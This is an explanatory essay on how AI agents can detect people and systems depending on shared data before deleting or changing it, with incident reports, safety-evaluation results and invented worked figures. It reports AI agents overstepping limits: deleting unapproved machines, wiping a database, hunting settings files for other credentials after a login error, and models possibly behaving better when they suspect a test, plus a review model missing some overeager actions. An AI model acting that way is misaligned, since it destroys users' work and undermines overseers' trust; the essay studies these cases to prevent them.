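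Doing the repair in the middle of the night would have affected fewer people, but it wouldn't have stopped the tool from adding the extra devices. A limit on how much the system could switch off at once probably would have prevented the outage. The same applies to an agent that has a two-hour window for deleting old files. If both copies of each file are on its list, it can check 500 files individually, find that each has a second copy, and delete them all.

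The outage also weakens the case for letting an agent repair its own mistakes at 3 a.m. Microsoft's automatic system for undoing failed changes tried several times, but it couldn't reach the devices because it relied on the connection that the change had cut. An agent running on OpenAI's models might have had a similar problem that morning, getting errors from its model when its user needed it to fix something.

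Microsoft's engineers stopped all physical work in the region, but they couldn't connect the outage with the repair. The preparation had failed before the repair took place, and the equipment still looked healthy. Surfing Complexity guesses that the repair was missing from the record of recent events because it had never been completed. If so, an agent should record a change before it starts preparing for it, even inside an agreed window, so that anyone responding to an outage can find it.

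## How can an agent find people and systems it cannot see?

An agent needs to know whom to notify of a change and who would notice a fault at a given hour. It therefore has to look for people and systems that depend on what it is changing before assuming there are none. Most of this search only involves reading data, so it takes little effort and is safe, although a very large query can slow down a busy database. The easiest place to start is the agent's own record of its work. The agent usually asks the user last, because answering takes up a person's time.

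### Who made it and who owns it

An agent that keeps a list of the files, branches and jobs it has created during a task should assume that anything not on the list belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's safeguard for Claude Code has a similar rule: by default, it blocks changes to shared resources and to jobs the agent didn't create.

An agent can also find people's names in ownership records. Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, records an author for every change. A code-owners file lists who should review changes to each folder, and cloud services let staff label a server with its owner. If any of these records names someone other than the user, the agent has a good reason to stop and ask. The user's own name is much weaker evidence that the agent can safely proceed, because several people may share one account and agents often save their work under their user's name.

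People can also depend on something they don't own. The accountant neither made the shop's table nor owns it. In a chapter on retiring old software, Google reports that every organisation of reasonable size has projects that people still use but nobody clearly owns. Sometimes the original team has moved on to a replacement while a critical project still relies on the old version. An agent looking for things to clean up would be drawn to these projects because they look abandoned.

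### Who is using it now

Current use is the most direct evidence that a person or system depends on a resource. A database can list its open connections, and a computer can list its running programs and scheduled jobs. A web server's access log shows which addresses have requested pages.

An agent can have evidence that a machine is in use and still ignore it. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes a user who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find those machines where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. The running programs should have made the model stop, but it seems to have treated them as part of the cleanup.

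A list of connections shows only the connections open when the agent asks for it. Logs go back further, but many systems delete them after a few weeks. One connection may also carry requests from thousands of customers. If a content delivery network serves copies of a web page, most visits never reach the original server's log. The shop's list of scheduled jobs would also miss the accountant's job if it ran on the accountant's own computer.

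Some databases record when anything last read a table. But a nightly backup reads every table, so the latest recorded read may always be from last night, even if no person or other program has read the table since June.

For finding rare visitors, the list of accounts with permission to read a table is often more useful than a log. An account normally keeps its permission between visits, so the agent could find the accountant's account on any day of the year. The list doesn't show whether anyone still uses the permission, and it doesn't reveal a visitor who borrows the owner's login.

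### What others have declared

An agent can find some dependents in existing records. A package registry lists the published packages that import a given one, and a large company may have a service catalogue showing which of its systems call which others. Databases store foreign keys, which require entries in one table to match entries in another. An agent can also look up webhooks, which are addresses that a service automatically notifies of an event, and DNS records, which connect internet names to servers.

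Most of these declarations are recorded on the dependent's side. The accountant's script contains the name of the shop's table, but the table contains no reference to the script. Likewise, a business partner can point one of its own web addresses at the shop's server without adding anything to the shop's DNS records. The agent therefore has to search the places where dependents might be, and it can reach only some of those places.

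Google has unusually good records, with a single shared store of code and a graph of what depends on what. It finds that automated analysis can often detect all the code that uses a given piece of code. Connections between running systems are harder to find. According to Google, some teams don't know that they depend on an obsolete system, and analysis can miss the connection too. Google sometimes switches the old system off briefly to see who complains, but unlike analysis, this test changes a running system. An agent with access to one small business's code should expect to miss more connections than Google does.

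A text search also misses names that a program builds while running, such as "sales_" followed by the year. It may also find dependents that no longer exist, such as a webhook pointing to a server that closed years ago. The agent should follow up doubtful entries, because checking an outdated one usually takes one question, while missing a real dependent could ruin the accountant's quarterly work.

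Some database programs refuse to delete a table if a foreign key in another table references it, but they often have an option that removes the foreign key and deletes the table anyway. An agent can look up the foreign keys before it tries to delete anything. If it tries first and the database refuses, it has learned that something depends on the table, and using the option would mean ignoring that dependency.

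### Signs that people are already coordinating

People who share a system sometimes leave messages for each other, such as change calendars, posted notices, settings that mark a freeze, or do-not-edit comments at the top of files. Programs do something similar with lock files, which mark something as in use. These messages can be more useful than log entries because an agent may learn from them when to wait and whom to contact.

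A program that crashes may leave its lock file behind, so the agent should check whether the program is still running before it treats the lock as current. It needs to check on the right computer, since the program may be running on another one that shares the folder. If the agent can't tell whether the program is running, it should leave the lock alone.

The absence of such messages is weak evidence that nobody will be affected in a one-person shop, where nobody would have thought to set up a change calendar. It is stronger evidence in a company that announces all its database work, but even there, someone who depends on the table and expects it to stay where it is has no reason to post anything.

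Anyone who can write to the system can also leave a false message, as the fake system update in *Agents of Chaos* showed. An agent can reasonably believe a warning more readily than a permission, because a false freeze notice usually causes a delay, while an agent that acts on a false note that a table is safe to delete could destroy the only copy.

### Asking the user

The user may be able to answer in seconds what the agent couldn't find in an hour, but the wording of the question matters. If the agent asks "Does anyone else use this table?", a user who wants the job finished may quickly say no. "An account called books_ro can read this table. Whose is it?" gives the user something to recognise and makes it easier to admit not knowing.

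The user may not know. Kik's team didn't know its software relied on left-pad, and the shop owner has forgotten what the table was for. Her "no" is mainly evidence that she can't think of anyone. If she answers "I'm not sure", the agent should probably keep the table for now.

An agent that asks a question can keep doing other work while it waits. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, can ask the user a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, the model makes sensible assumptions on minor matters but waits on consequential ones. Deleting a table whose purpose nobody remembers is consequential, even if the table is small.

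### What an intact vase reveals

When no record names anyone and the user can't remember, the state of the system may still be evidence of what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot begins work there.

In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot that considers only the instruction walks through the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still whole. If she didn't care about it, she might well have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she cares.

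The method looks for the preferences that make the observed state most likely. Let s₀ be the state in which the robot starts, and θ a set of numbers for how much Alice likes or dislikes things such as broken vases. For each θ, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(a past ending in s₀ | θ)

The robot then chooses the θ with the highest total. The calculation assumes that Alice mostly, but not always, did what suited her. Finally, the robot combines her inferred preferences with its instructions, using a weight that sets how much each counts.

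Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice would break the vase on 20% of her walks across the room if she didn't care about it and on 1% if she did. The chance that the vase is still whole after ten walks is about 11% (0.8¹⁰) if she doesn't care and about 90% (0.99¹⁰) if she does. A robot that started with even odds and sees the vase whole after ten walks should be about 89% sure that she cares. After one walk it should be only 55% sure, so an unbroken vase is stronger evidence the longer people have been using the room.

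Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and in another test it worked out from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. They compared it with a simpler rule that penalised any difference from the starting state. Under that rule, a robot in a room with a moving toy train immediately broke the train to keep it in place. An agent told to leave everything as it found it might make a similar mistake by stopping a job that updates a file every hour.

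The method failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She had never had a chance to break it, so the robot could learn nothing about her wishes from finding it intact, and it walked through the vase. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase.

Files and tables survive by default, so the fact that a table still exists is often not evidence that anyone wants it. Upkeep seems to be better evidence. Recent corrections, or read permission granted to one extra account, show that somebody has taken trouble over the table.

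The researchers call some of their assumptions unrealistic. Their robot knew exactly how its world worked, and they wrote the list of things Alice might care about by hand. Alice was also the only person who had acted there. On a shared server, many people and programs have left traces, and a tidy folder may reflect the wishes of someone the user has never met. Among other future work, the researchers suggest that the robot could tell Alice when its instructions conflict with her apparent wishes and ask her for more information. Telling the user about the conflict and asking is probably the safest way for an agent to use such an inference too.

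### Where the checks can fail together

The checks can all come back empty for the same reason, which is that the agent's account isn't allowed to see other users. Several common tools then return a shorter list and no error message:

| What the agent asks for | What an account with limited permissions may get |
|---|---|
| Open connections in MySQL, a database program | Only its own connections |
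| Open connections in PostgreSQL, another database program | Everyone's connections, with most details of other people's left blank |
| Running programs on a Linux computer whose administrator hides them | Only its own programs |
| Scheduled jobs on Linux, with the usual command | Only its own jobs |

An empty log can mean that nobody used the system, that logging was off, or that the agent isn't allowed to read the entries. The agent can check by looking for activity that must be there. If the shop's website reads the database all day and the agent can't find those reads in the log, it couldn't have found the accountant's job there either.

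In that case, the agent should report that it couldn't check and ask for permission to read the log, rather than look for another way in. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's safeguard, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. An agent looking for dependents has a better motive, but a token it finds could still belong to somebody else's work.

People who use copies of the data are harder to find, because giving the agent more permission doesn't help. If someone exported the table to a spreadsheet in March and emailed it to six people, none of the six appears in any record of the database. They may not need a warning if the agent deletes the table, since their spreadsheets would remain intact, but they would need one if it corrected a wrong figure, since their copies would still have the old one. A nightly copying script is a useful clue.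 It appears in the log as one reader, but the agent can ask where the copy goes and who uses it.

Even a complete list of users would leave out what each of them relies on. Engineers at Google have a rule about this, Hyrum's law, named after their colleague Hyrum Wright. It holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on everything they can observe about it, whatever its documentation promises. (An interface is the part of a system that other programs use.)

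Google's example is a type of collection that doesn't guarantee the order of its items. A programmer puts in five items, sees the order they come back in and writes code that works only with that order. The code fails when a later update changes the order. Some programming languages now shuffle the items on purpose so that nobody can rely on the order. But some programs use the shuffling as a source of random numbers and would break if it were removed.

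Although the law is about systems with many users and the shop's table has one known reader, it still gives an agent good reason to ask what a dependent uses as well as who the dependent is. The accountant's job might read the fourth column of the table as the tax, whatever its heading. If so, an agent that put the columns in a more sensible order would make the accounts wrong without deleting any data.

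### Do models notice other people's work?

OpenAI tested part of this for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The agent worked for a long time in a workspace that also contained simulated changes by a user, then had to undo its own changes without disturbing the user's. The table gives the scores, where 1 is best, beside those from a more general test of avoiding destructive actions.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved the user's work | Undid its own changes perfectly |
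|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the general test but worse at preserving the user's work, so avoiding destructive actions in general and recognising someone else's work seem to be partly separate skills. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so GPT-5.5 would presumably score higher than 0.57 on ordinary tasks.

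OpenAI had trained its agents for this kind of task, and the improvement may not extend far beyond it. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking to replay parts of its staff's coding sessions, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own significantly more often. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that comparison was low severity.

The GPT-5.6 tests put user changes in the workspace and measured how well the model avoided overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, while Luna, the smallest of the new models, scored 0.73. When the model also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. OpenAI had previously given its models extra prompts to be careful and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, so Sol and GPT-5.5 may not have been tested with the same prompts.

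OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results from tests in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. Without instructions on when to ask for confirmation, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and disrupted a service in 0.8%, while Astra did neither. With those instructions, neither model took a destructive action, but Sol disrupted a service in 1.0% of cases and Astra in 0.3%.

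Astra's zeros are encouraging, but the model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In a separate simulation of coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

Success on other safety tests is a poor substitute for these. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 sets of tests and ran twelve models on four of them. They found no evidence that the four ranked the models alike, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The four covered harmful requests, planted instructions and misaligned goals. Destructive side effects belong to a different category, tool misuse, so a model's rank on refusing harmful requests probably does little to predict whether it will avoid destroying a colleague's files.

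A second model that checks the agent's actions can catch some of what the agent misses. Anthropic's blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real overeager ones, or about nine. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. It also receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not their results, so only the agent can see a colleague's name in a list of running jobs.

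In OpenAI's editing tests, the other person's changes are always in the workspace, where a careful agent could find them. The accountant's job would be outside the workspace, so a good score on those tests is only indirect evidence that an agent would think to look for the accountant.

### Checking the shop's table

Suppose the shop's agent runs the checks before it deletes anything. The results are invented, but they fit what the owner knows.

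| What the agent looks at | What it finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Its own record of the task | It didn't create the table | Somebody else did |
| The table's owner | The shop owner, as for every table | Almost nothing |
| Open connections | The website and the agent | Nobody else is connected at this moment |
| Accounts that can read the table | The website's account and "books_ro" | Somebody once arranged separate access |
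| Foreign keys and the shop's code | No mention of the table | Probably nothing inside the shop needs it |
| Notices and calendars | None | Very little, in a shop run by one person |

Only the second account points to anyone outside the shop, but that is enough reason to ask the owner about it. She may well remember setting up books_ro for her accountant, even though she has forgotten the table. She or the agent can then ask the accountant which columns the job reads and when it next runs.

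If the accountant uses the owner's login, the agent has no second account to find. Every check could find nothing, the owner could honestly say she knows of nobody, and the job would still fail at the end of the quarter.

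## When is finding no users enough to conclude there are none?

If an agent finds no users of the shop's table, the value of that result depends on how likely its checks were to find a user if one existed. A one-day log will show a program that reads the table every day, but it will almost certainly miss one that reads it once a year.

When ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, adds a new ending like ".com", it can break private networks that already use that ending internally, and it can't see inside those networks to check. ICANN's *Name Collision Analysis Project Study Two Report* (2024) recounts how consultants warned in 2013 that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", because an ending that looked unused might be common on private networks. Some people later used the same saying to question whether ICANN's method of warning those networks had worked. A 2020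 study argued in response that the longer nobody reported a failure, the less likely a failure became. Both points are right, and Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give each.

### How much a silent log proves

Let P be the chance, before looking, that a dependent exists, and s the chance that the log would show no reads if one did. If there is no dependent, the log is certain to show none. Bayes' rule then gives:

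chance of a dependent, given no reads = P × s ÷ (P × s + 1 − P)

Suppose the shop's agent starts with a 30% chance that somebody depends on the table. The table below gives invented shares for how often such a dependent would read it. The log starts at a random point in the reader's cycle, so t days of logs miss someone who reads every T days with probability 1 − t/T, or zero once t reaches T. For 30 days of logs:

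| How often the dependent reads the table | Share of possible dependents | Chance that the log misses it | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Weekly | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Monthly | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Quarterly | 10% | 61/91 ≈ 67% | 6.7% |
| Yearly | 5% | 335/365 ≈ 92% | 4.6% |

The last column adds up to s ≈ 11.3%, so the chance of a dependent is now 0.30 × 0.113 ÷ (0.30 × 0.113 + 0.70) ≈ 4.6%.

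The same steps give about 17% after one day, 10% after seven and 1.6% after 91. The first day makes the biggest difference because half of the possible dependents read the table daily. After a month, the only possible dependents left are quarterly and yearly readers, such as the accountant.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. After the same 30 days with no reads, a prior of 10% would leave a 1.2% chance that a user exists, and a prior of 60% would leave 14%. The result also depends on how often possible dependents read the table. With the original prior, if 30% of them read quarterly and 15% yearly, the chance after 30 days would be about 13%, and it would take 91 days to fall to 4.6%. An accounting table probably has more of these infrequent readers than a table of shopping baskets.

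Real readers don't come at random times, which can help. Many accounting jobs run just after a quarter ends, so ten days of logs from early April may be more useful for detecting an accountant's use than all the logs from May and June.

The log may also be unable to record some reads. If there is a 5% chance of this, the chance that a dependent exists after 30 days is 6.3% instead of 4.6%, and it stays above about 2.1% however long the agent waits. Tinybird, a company that runs databases for its customers, deleted live files because of this kind of failure. Its cleanup program listed the files in use, but the listing step sometimes timed out without an error, and later steps treated files missing from the incomplete list as unused. A similar script from the cloud company CoreWeave is safer because it skips any file whose last access date is missing from its input.

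### When a notice pays for itself

Suppose that deleting the table without warning would cost a dependent $20,000, and that a notice costs $5 and prevents 80% of the loss. (These figures are invented too.) If a dependent exists, the notice saves $16,000, so it's worth sending whenever:

chance of a dependent > 5 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 0.03%

That is about one chance in 3,200. After 30 days with no sign of users, the notice saves an expected $740, and after 91 days it still saves about $250.

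To lower the probability of a dependent from 30% to 0.03%, the agent needs evidence that is about 1,400 times more likely if there is no dependent than if there is one. Thirty days without a logged read is about nine times more likely, and 91 days about 27 times. With this mix of readers, the agent would need roughly 360 days of complete logs before it could reasonably skip the notice. If there is a 5% chance that the log doesn't record the reads, the agent can't reach 0.03% however long it waits.

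Some large errors in the estimates would not change the decision to send a notice. If only one dependent in ten read it, the threshold would rise to about 0.3%, still well below the 1.6% chance of a dependent that remains after 91 days of silence. The decision is more sensitive to the size of the loss. If the deletion would cost the dependent only $200, the threshold is 3.1%, so the notice is worth sending after 30 days of silence but not after 91.

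Meta sends a notice even after unusually thorough checks. Its cleanup system searches the company's code for references to each type of data and counts reads in the live systems, excluding those by backup software (Meta, 2023). When the system finds no use, it still files a ticket to tell the responsible team that deletion will go ahead, but it doesn't wait for a reply. Meta says its engineers occasionally find data in use that the system had classed as unused.

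### Notices also cost attention

The $5 covers writing and sending the notice but not reading it. If 400 people each spend half a minute reading it and their time is worth $60 an hour, that adds $200 and raises the threshold to about 1.3%. With 4,000 readers the threshold rises to 12.5%, and the notice would no longer be worth its cost after a week of silence. The rule therefore supports telling a table's likely users, or posting where they already look, much more strongly than emailing a whole company.

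A poorly targeted notice can also create work. Microsoft (2012) published an employee's account of a message that asked people on a mailing list to check the form of their server's name and reply to everyone if it was wrong. Many did, and others then replied to everyone asking them to stop.

Even accurate notices can arrive faster than people can deal with them. At the delivery company DoorDash, a daily job files a ticket for each feature flag (a switch in the software) that meets the company's definition of stale, which includes going 90 days without modification. The company has tens of thousands of flags and estimates that clearing the stale ones by hand would take thousands of engineering hours.

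People are more likely to miss important notices in a crowded channel. Suppose one notice a year would prevent a $16,000 loss if the right person read it, and 200 trivial notices in the same channel lower the chance that they read it from 90% to 40%. The trivial notices then add $8,000 of expected loss, or $40 each, which is eight times the cost of sending one. An agent that cleans up 40 tables should probably send one message listing them all, riskiest first, and leave out its own temporary files.

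### Switching something off to see who complains

If the logs show no use and nobody has answered the notice, the agent or its user could switch the table off briefly to see who complains, as Google sometimes does with obsolete systems. Engineers call this a scream test. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how the company used one when it had poor records of who owned its servers. About 15% of the machines were unused, far more than the engineers had expected.

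According to *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022), which quotes an earlier account by the company, engineers checked whether each server had a recorded owner before shutting servers down, and in some cases retired the server with the owner's help. The company has since replaced the scream test with clearer ownership records and a review every six months.

A scream test can catch users that a log can't record, because it interrupts them. But it covers no more time than a log of the same length, so a one-day test has only a 1 in 91 chance of catching the accountant's quarterly job. Microsoft found that some of its machines were needed only a few days a month or at busy times of year, and a short test could easily miss them.

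A brownout is a scheduled version of the same test, usually for something that will soon be removed for good. GitHub used brownouts when retiring some old addresses that other companies' programs called. In its notice, GitHub (2022) gave the starting times of a 12-hour brownout on 1 March and a 24-hour one on 8 March, with removal a week later. After the first brownout, GitHub postponed the removal by months because, according to its *Paused* (2022), measurements and complaints had given it a new understanding of the effect on users. The brownout had revealed effects that GitHub hadn't learned about by announcing the change.

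Brownouts also reach people who missed or ignored the notices. On a materials-science forum, the user pietrof wrote in *Deprecation of Legacy API* that his group had run into a "brownout day" and was now planning to move to the new service. He wanted to know the retirement date, but the information shown during the brownout had disappeared when the service came back. It should have remained available somewhere.

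The length of a brownout is a compromise. GitHub (2018) cancelled a planned week-long brownout as too disruptive and replaced it with a series of increasingly long ones. For a later retirement, GitHub (2025) scheduled a four-hour brownout and an eight-hour one. Thryv, which sells software to small businesses, warns its customers 48 hours before each brownout and lets them opt out.

Google has used planned outages for a service it intended to keep. Chubby is a lock service, which helps programs agree on which of them may use something at a given moment. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams built services that couldn't work without it, and when it did fail, the public often noticed. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users build on the performance they actually get. This is Hyrum's law applied to reliability. Google therefore decided that if no real failure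 had brought Chubby down to its reliability target in a given quarter, engineers would take it down on purpose. Teams that depended on it too heavily found out early, while the problem was still fairly easy to fix.

### A test is also an outage

ICANN has measured how such a test affects the users it finds. Since August 2014, each new domain ending has had to go through "controlled interruption" before normal use. ICANN's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, for at least 90 continuous days, any program that looks up a name with that ending gets the address 127.0.53.53. The address leads nowhere, but it appears in system logs, where an administrator can search for it to find out what happened.

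ICANN's *Root Cause Analysis* (2023) covers 885 domain name endings added over almost seven years. ICANN received 34 reports of trouble with endings that had to go through the test, 25 during the test period and nine afterwards. For four of the five endings with late reports, the test address was still in place after the required period. Seven of the 34 reports described severe effects and ten described significant ones. One organisation with more than 30,000 employees had trouble reaching its own internal network, and another report mentioned 1,400 servers in 800 schools. More people were probably affected than the reports show, since the form asked only for reports of severe harm.

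The interruptions alerted people before the new endings went into normal use, when worse problems could have followed, such as private traffic going to strangers. But they also caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent. ICANN's security committee had foreseen this risk and, in its *SSAC Comment Concerning JAS Phase One Report*, advised alternating interruptions with periods of normal operation so that affected businesses could keep working.

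A scream test therefore doesn't excuse an agent from the usual practices, because the test is itself a disruptive change. It needs a notice, partly because the result is less reliable without one. If the table disappears for a day without explanation, the accountant may look for a bug in the job, try again the next morning and find that it works. Nobody complains to the shop, and the agent wrongly concludes that nobody uses the table.

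The test also needs a maintenance window when likely users are at work to notice the interruption and someone can switch the table back on at once. A test at the end of the quarter would best show whether the accountant uses the table, but it would also do the most harm, so a freeze should still rule it out.

Finally, somebody with authority over the system has to agree to the test. Microsoft, GitHub and Google interrupted services they ran themselves. *Name Collisions* (Galvin, 2026) sets out a process for future domain endings in which applicants can study public data and propose ways to reduce the risk. But the live trial is part of a review team's assessment, and ICANN's Board makes the final decision. The shop's owner can approve a test on her own table. An agent that merely has a login for someone else's server has no authority to switch things off there to find out who uses them.

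### Disabling before deleting

An agent that needs to delete something can disable it first and leave it disabled, rather than restoring it after a few hours as in a scream test. The data stays intact, so access can be restored quickly if someone complains.

Meta's cleanup system files a ticket, later blocks all reads and writes, and deletes the data only after a further period. In one of Meta's databases, any attempt to use blocked data produces an error, so the affected team has a clear sign that something is wrong. The system removed 12.8 million types of data in a year, too many for people to practically approve one by one.

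How the agent disables the table affects what it can learn. Removing the books_ro account's permission would reveal only whether that account is in use, and miss an accountant who used the owner's login. Renaming the table would interrupt every reader that uses the old name. The new name can include a short message, such as "ask_owner_before_june", which the accountant would see when they opened the database to find out why their job had failed. Replacing the table with an empty one would be worse than either, because the accountant's job might run without an error and report no sales.

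CoreWeave recommends a gentler method for files. A script marks files that nobody has read for 90 days, then waits another 30 days. The files remain readable during that time, and the script keeps any that somebody reads. However, infrequent readers get no warning. After the 30 days, the script deletes the remaining files reversibly, and CoreWeave suggests waiting 30 more days before removing them permanently. It advises against this method for files that are the only authoritative copy and would be impossible or very expensive to replace, which may well be true of the shop's table.

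### How long to keep the copy

Many recovery periods are a month or less. Google Cloud keeps deleted files for seven days by default and lets customers choose up to 90. Netflix's deletion system allows recovery within 30 days (InfoQ, 2025).

The shop's figures show why a month may be too short. Suppose the agent sees no one use the table for 30 days, then disables it without notice and keeps a copy. Someone who depends on the table loses nothing if they come looking for it while the copy exists, but loses $20,000 if they come later.

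| How long the copy lasts | Chance that a dependent first comes looking after it is gone | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No copy | 4.6% | $920 |
| 7 days | 4.3% | $850 |
| 30 days | 3.1% | $620 |
| 90 days | 1.4% | $270 |
| One year | 0%, since the example has no rarer readers | $0 |

A seven-day copy protects well against mistakes that someone notices quickly, but it barely helps someone who reads the data once a quarter. Keeping the copy for 90 days instead of 30 saves an expected $350, and storing a small shop's table for those two extra months would normally cost far less. A sensible default is to keep the copy slightly longer than the longest interval at which anyone might plausibly use the data. For accounts, that usually means just over a year.

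Google's *Data Integrity* gives a shorter figure of 60 days. In the company's experience, people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within that time, so the case for keeping deleted data longer may not be strong. That is reasonable for an email account that its owner opens every day. But the same chapter reports that, in a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual damage that nobody noticed until weeks or months later.

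Privacy can limit how long a disabled table may be kept. If a customer has asked the shop to erase their details, keeping them in the table for another year would defeat the request. The agent should ask the owner whether the retained copy can leave those details out. A notice also matters more when the table is kept for less time, because the accountant has less time to object.

The agent also needs to know that the copy works. Tinybird recovered everything it had deleted by mistake, but the recovery was much more complex than it had expected. Google advises teams to rehearse the whole recovery, because a backup can be empty or incomplete without anyone noticing. For the shop's table, the agent could restore the copy under another name and compare its rows with the original before deleting anything.

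## When may an agent set one of these norms aside?

An agent can set aside a change notice, a maintenance window or a freeze that would benefit nobody. Each practice needs its own test, and the agent can often apply the tests for notices and windows by itself because the evidence is in the system it is changing. A freeze is harder to judge because the reason for it may not be written down anywhere.

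### What makes each norm empty

An agent can skip a notice if nobody would act differently after reading it. Acting differently includes doing less, as when Grafana's customers could skip an investigation once they knew the service would recover by itself. It also includes what people do weeks later, when they read the notice while looking for the cause of a fault. An agent therefore needn't announce that it has deleted temporary files it made an hour ago. It should announce that it has renamed a column in a shared table, even if it has found no program that reads the column, because even a small chance that one exists justifies a notice that takes little effort to write.

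A maintenance window serves no purpose if the change interrupts nothing that anyone uses, such as an edit to a private copy of the code. Adding an index to the shop's table of orders to speed up searches can be less harmless than it looks, because in some database programs the ordinary command stops the shop from saving new orders until it finishes. The agent also has to consider what would stop working if the change failed.

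The two tests can have different results. Correcting a wrong figure from last year interrupts nobody, so the agent can do it at any hour, but the accountant still needs to hear about it.

A freeze becomes moot only when its reason has lapsed, and whoever declared it is the one to say whether it has. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats many rules as stored agreements that can become moot, like an "emergency vehicles only" sign once the emergency is over. Everyone can see the reason for that sign, but an agent may not know every reason for a freeze. Suppose a shop owner says "no changes until the launch", and on Tuesday the agent sees the new product go on sale. She may also be waiting for her payment company to inspect the site on Thursday, which she never mentioned. So the agent needs to ask her whether the freeze is over, unless she gave an end date.

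Anthropic applies the same rule in its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying" holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the model judges that the condition has been met.

Users can also contradict their own freeze because they have forgotten it. OpenAI addresses a similar problem in its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later orders a lava cake, the model checks first, unless the user acknowledges the earlier rule. An agent could likewise mention a freeze once and then accept the user's answer. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly. That has some merit, because a freeze that users can lift in one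 sentence helps if they forgot it but won't stop them from giving in to temptation.

### When there is no second person to approve

Approval norms can lapse when a business is too small to follow them, but coordination norms still apply. In a one-person business, nobody else can review the owner's changes, so an agent shouldn't wait for a second reviewer, though it still needs the owner's approval. If the shop's accountant relies on a table, the agent also still needs to give the accountant notice before changing it.

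Changes to Claude Code's auto mode follow this division fairly closely. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. When it launched in March, one default rule stopped the agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch because "this bypasses pull request review" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November, Anthropic allowed such pushes by default. The company doesn't explain the change, but the new default suits a programmer with no reviewer, and a project that has reviewers can still set its server to reject direct pushes.

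Over the same months, Anthropic expanded the protections for other people's work. A June release blocked the agent from amending a commit it hadn't made in that session, and from destroying a set of cloud resources unless the user had asked it to destroy that specific set. The agent's new permission to push also excludes branches with names like "production", presumably because a push there can change what outsiders see.

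Auto mode still blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. That can be a nuisance for someone working alone, but an open pull request at least suggests that somebody meant to review it. Before an agent concludes that there is no second person, it should look for other signs of one, such as a code-owners file or the names of past reviewers, and it should count reviewers who are only away on holiday.

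### Urgent repairs, waivers and rules nobody owns

Some freezes include an exception for emergencies. GitLab's strictest freeze, for example, has one for serious incidents. This makes sense because a freeze is meant to keep the service running. The decision is harder when nobody wrote down an exception.

Suppose the shop's checkout fails at noon on Black Friday, during a freeze, while the owner is on a five-hour flight. (All the figures here are invented.) The shop is losing 40 orders an hour, so waiting for her will lose 200. The agent has a repair that takes 15 minutes and works nine times in ten. If a failed repair leaves things no worse, acting loses an expected 29 orders:

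0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29

If a failed repair would also destroy the records of 2,000 orders that customers have already placed, the result changes:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (200 + 2,000) = 229

Restoring yesterday's version of the checkout page is probably the first kind of repair. Editing the orders database is the second kind, so waiting is better.

Even if the calculation favours a repair, the agent doesn't have permission to make it, and the emergency may not be real. Replit's agent blamed its deletion on panic over some empty query results, and the agent in *Agents of Chaos* spread word of an emergency that a researcher had made up. Without a written exception, the agent should try to reach anyone who can lift the freeze, prepare the repair and wait. The shop could lose 200 orders while the agent waits. The agent can avoid this by asking, on the day the owner declares the freeze, whether it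 may restore the previous version if the checkout fails and it can't reach her. If it does make a repair during a freeze, it should announce it at once, since other people have planned on nothing changing.

A user might also waive a norm that protects somebody else. The shop owner might say, "Just delete it, don't bother telling anyone." She can waive her own right to confirm each step, but the warning protects the accountant, and the owner may not know that skipping it could mean 16 hours of extra work. Still, it is her table, she may have already phoned the accountant, and an agent that overrules its user whenever it can imagine someone being harmed would be hard to work with.

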